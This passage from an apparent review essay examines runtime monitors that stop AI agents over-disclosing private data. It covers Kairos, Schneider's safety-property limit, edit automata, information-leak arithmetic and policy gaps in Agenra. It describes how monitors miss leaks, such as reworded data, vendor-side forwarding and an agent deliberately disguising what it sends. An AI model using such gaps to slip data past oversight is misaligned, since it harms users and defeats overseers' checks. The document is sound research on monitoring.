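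Hempel and colleagues consider checks on tool calls and checks at the boundary complementary, which seems right for privacy too. A filter on the booking call can detect that a sentence is in the notes field, and a monitor on the network can stop a script from contacting the clinic some other way. But both studies tested attacks, so neither shows how often such a monitor would stop an agent from telling a legitimate recipient too much.

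### The model's host and the tool's suppliers

The company that hosts the language model receives more of Ana's data than the clinic does. To write the booking note, the model needs her calendar and referral letter in its context, so the agent sends both to the host. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always releases it, on the assumption that the host does not collude with an attacker. Joos and Pradel also trust the host, and their monitor sends a model the details of the requests it judges. GAAP, a data-tracking system by Stanley and colleagues, instead treats the host as a recipient that needs permission. Hempel and colleagues point out that running the model inside the isolated environment would remove the need to trust a host.

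The other easily missed recipients are the services to which a tool passes data. If the tool runs inside Kairos's virtual machine, its requests cross the boundary like any others. But Ana's booking tool runs on the vendor's server, so no monitor on her side would see the vendor forward her note to a text-message service. Data can also leave through a service inside an organisation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that blocking an agent's direct connections does not achieve complete mediation if a service the agent is allowed to use will make outside requests on its behalf.

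### What a single run cannot show

A monitor that sees every message may still be unable to detect whether one depends on a secret. Schneider proved a general limit of this kind for monitors that watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a rule.

Let Π be the set of all runs a program can produce. A monitor sees one run at a time, so it can enforce a policy *P* only if the policy amounts to a test *p* that each run σ must pass separately:

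*P*(Π) is true exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every σ in Π

The monitor also can't use information about the future, and it has to reject a bad run at some definite point. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some bad thing never happens, and once it has happened, nothing later can repair the run. One example is "never send a message after reading a file", which a monitor can enforce by remembering whether the program has read a file.

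"The message does not depend on the secret" is not a safety property. For example, Ana's two o'clock appointment might be with either a lawyer or a dentist, and her agent might ask the clinic for a session at either 15:00 or 15:30. The table shows which runs each of two agents can produce.

| Appointment | Time requested | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 15:00 | Possible | Possible |
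| Lawyer | 15:30 | Possible | Never |
| Dentist | 15:00 | Possible | Never |
| Dentist | 15:30 | Possible | Possible |

If Agent 1 picks the time at random, the time reveals nothing about the appointment. Agent 2's choice of time reveals the appointment to anyone who knows Agent 2's habits. But Agent 1 can produce both of Agent 2's runs, so a monitor that accepts all of Agent 1's runs has to accept all of Agent 2's. The agents differ in the runs that Agent 2 never produces, which the monitor can't observe.

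For a program without randomness, the policy Ana wants is that for any two secrets *s* and *s*′ and any other input *u*:

output(*s*, *u*) = output(*s*′, *u*)

This compares two runs, so no test of a single run is equivalent to it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the result to agents and concludes that guardrails that check one run cannot check purpose, which is defined by comparing runs. Necessity also depends on comparing runs, because a value is unnecessary if the task would have gone as well without it.

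Schneider's limit does not cover tools that analyse a program's code, because such analysis can reveal what the program would do in other runs. minTAP used this kind of analysis to tell from a rule's text that an attribute never affects the result. A language model has no comparable text to analyse. *PACE* (2026), which studies defences that act only on tool calls and their results, notes that a tool's code does not describe how the agent will choose the tool's inputs. *PACE* uses independence from secrets as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

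Another way around the limit is to rerun the agent with part of its input changed. Hempel and colleagues describe AttriGuard, which rewrites untrusted text so that it no longer contains commands, reruns the model, and blocks any call that the model no longer proposes. This takes about twice the tokens and three times as long. A monitor could similarly replace Ana's lawyer with a dentist and check whether the note changes. But, as with tests of necessity, a reliable comparison would take many reruns.

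A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule that guarantees independence. "Send nothing after reading the calendar" would protect Ana's appointment completely, but the agent couldn't book anything once it had looked for a free hour.

### Editing and delaying actions

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares them with monitors that can suppress individual actions, insert new ones, or do both. Monitors that can do both are called edit automata. A filter that replaces a hospital's address with a city works this way, since it suppresses one call and inserts another.

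Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. One example is the rule that any run that takes an action must eventually record an audit entry. This is not a safety property, because a run without an entry can still comply by recording one later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back every action, letting the program continue as if the actions had gone through, and releasing them all once the entry appears. The method works for any rule under which an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid, as long as a program can check each beginning and the rule allows doing nothing.

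Kairos uses this idea when it holds an effect for a later decision, but some actions can't wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs. The monitor can't report the email as sent and decide later whether to send it. If Ana's agent has to know whether the clinic has a free slot, the monitor must decide before the request goes out. Holding actions also reduces usefulness in long tasks. When open-ended tasks were tested under attack, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

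Delay probably helps less against over-disclosure than against attacks. A malicious file may show malicious behaviour when it runs, but the sentence about Ana's lawyer stays the same however long the monitor waits. Edit automata still examine only one run at a time, so they also cannot enforce independence from a secret.

### A disclosure of 1.585 bits

Suppose that a shop's agent knows each customer's income and sends a marketing company only a product tier: basic, standard or premium. Income alone determines the tier, and the three tiers are equally likely. The information that the tier *T* carries about the income *X*, in bits, is the uncertainty about the tier minus what would remain if one knew the income:

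I(*X*; *T*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *X*) = log₂ 3 − 0 ≈ 1.585

The marketing company learns 1.585 bits about the customer's income from the tier, without receiving an income figure. If there were 999 equally likely incomes, the full figure would carry 9.96 bits, and the tier would narrow the possibilities to 333.

When customer tiers differ in size, the average disclosure can be much smaller than the disclosure for some customers. If 80% of customers are basic, 15% standard and 5% premium, learning a customer's tier reveals 0.88 bits on average, but learning that a customer is premium reveals −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits.

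The table shows how two simple monitors would handle three messages, all written after the agent has read the income.

| Message | Information about income | Monitor that matches values | Monitor that tracks labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Income: $95,000" | 9.96 bits | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Tier: standard" | 1.585 bits | Allows | Blocks |
| "The order has shipped" | 0 bits | Allows | Blocks |

Matching outgoing text against private data misses the income tier unless someone has registered the rule that turns incomes into tiers, which Dong and colleagues' monitor allows. Tracking what the model has read blocks the shipping notice, because the model had already read the income. The notice reveals nothing about the income if the agent would have written the same words whatever the income was, but checking this again requires comparing runs.

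Hempel and colleagues faced the same choice with Kairos. It looks for pieces of sensitive text in outgoing data, and they acknowledge that it misses values the agent has transformed, such as Ana's reworded calendar entry. They say that tracking labels instead would defer nearly all effects after the first untrusted text.

A missed match does more harm to privacy than to protection against attacks. If Kairos fails to recognise that an address came from a trusted source, it defers the message for checking, but if it fails to recognise sensitive data, it may let the message through. Kairos's authorisation checks also assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise what it sends.

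The rule "never send personal data to this vendor" is formally a safety property, but enforcing it depends on a test for personal data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) separates rules that a program can check exactly from those that depend on a fallible judge, such as "contains PII" (personally identifiable information). Its guarantees hold only relative to the chosen test, or as a limit on the risk of error under stated assumptions. An otherwise flawless monitor that relied on ToolMinimize's basic classifier would miss more than half of direct identifiers.

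### Rules that nobody wrote

The last requirement is a correct policy. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a monitor and checked its core with Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. This nearly meets Anderson's demand for a monitor that people can analyse completely, although the surrounding Python code remains unverified.

In their main example, an agent may send Alice the public parts of a confidential report, but only once. An approved program extracts those parts, and the agent gets Alice's address from a designated directory. The first policy required the text to be classed as public, the address to match the directory and the agent to send no more than once, but it did not require the text to come from the approved program. When the researchers replayed recorded calls, the monitor allowed five that sent Alice other public text. Adding the missing rule blocked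 all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways of doing the task.

The new rule checked only which program had produced the text, so an agent could still run unrelated material through the approved program and send the result. Closing this gap took another rule, about where the program's input came from. The proofs covered how the monitor applied its rules, but in the paper's words, "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule".

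Changing a rule can also have unexpected effects. Suppose an agent has to delete file A and then file B, and the policy lists one permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and nothing is left for B. The agent can no longer finish the task, but it can delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker for such changes. In a test of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that kept the required tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. It does not check whether a revision is safe, and it approved a change that let the agent send Alice the report twice.

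Someone also has to translate the user's wishes into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the formal policy should allow the same things as the ordinary-language request it came from, in every situation the agent can reach. No program can check this directly because the request is ambiguous. A language model can write the policy or judge whether it matches the request, but then the guarantee depends on how the model interprets the request. For example, if Ana's policy allows the notes to contain only what the session requires, proving that the monitor enforces it means little until someone has decided whether the session requires mentioning her antidepressant.
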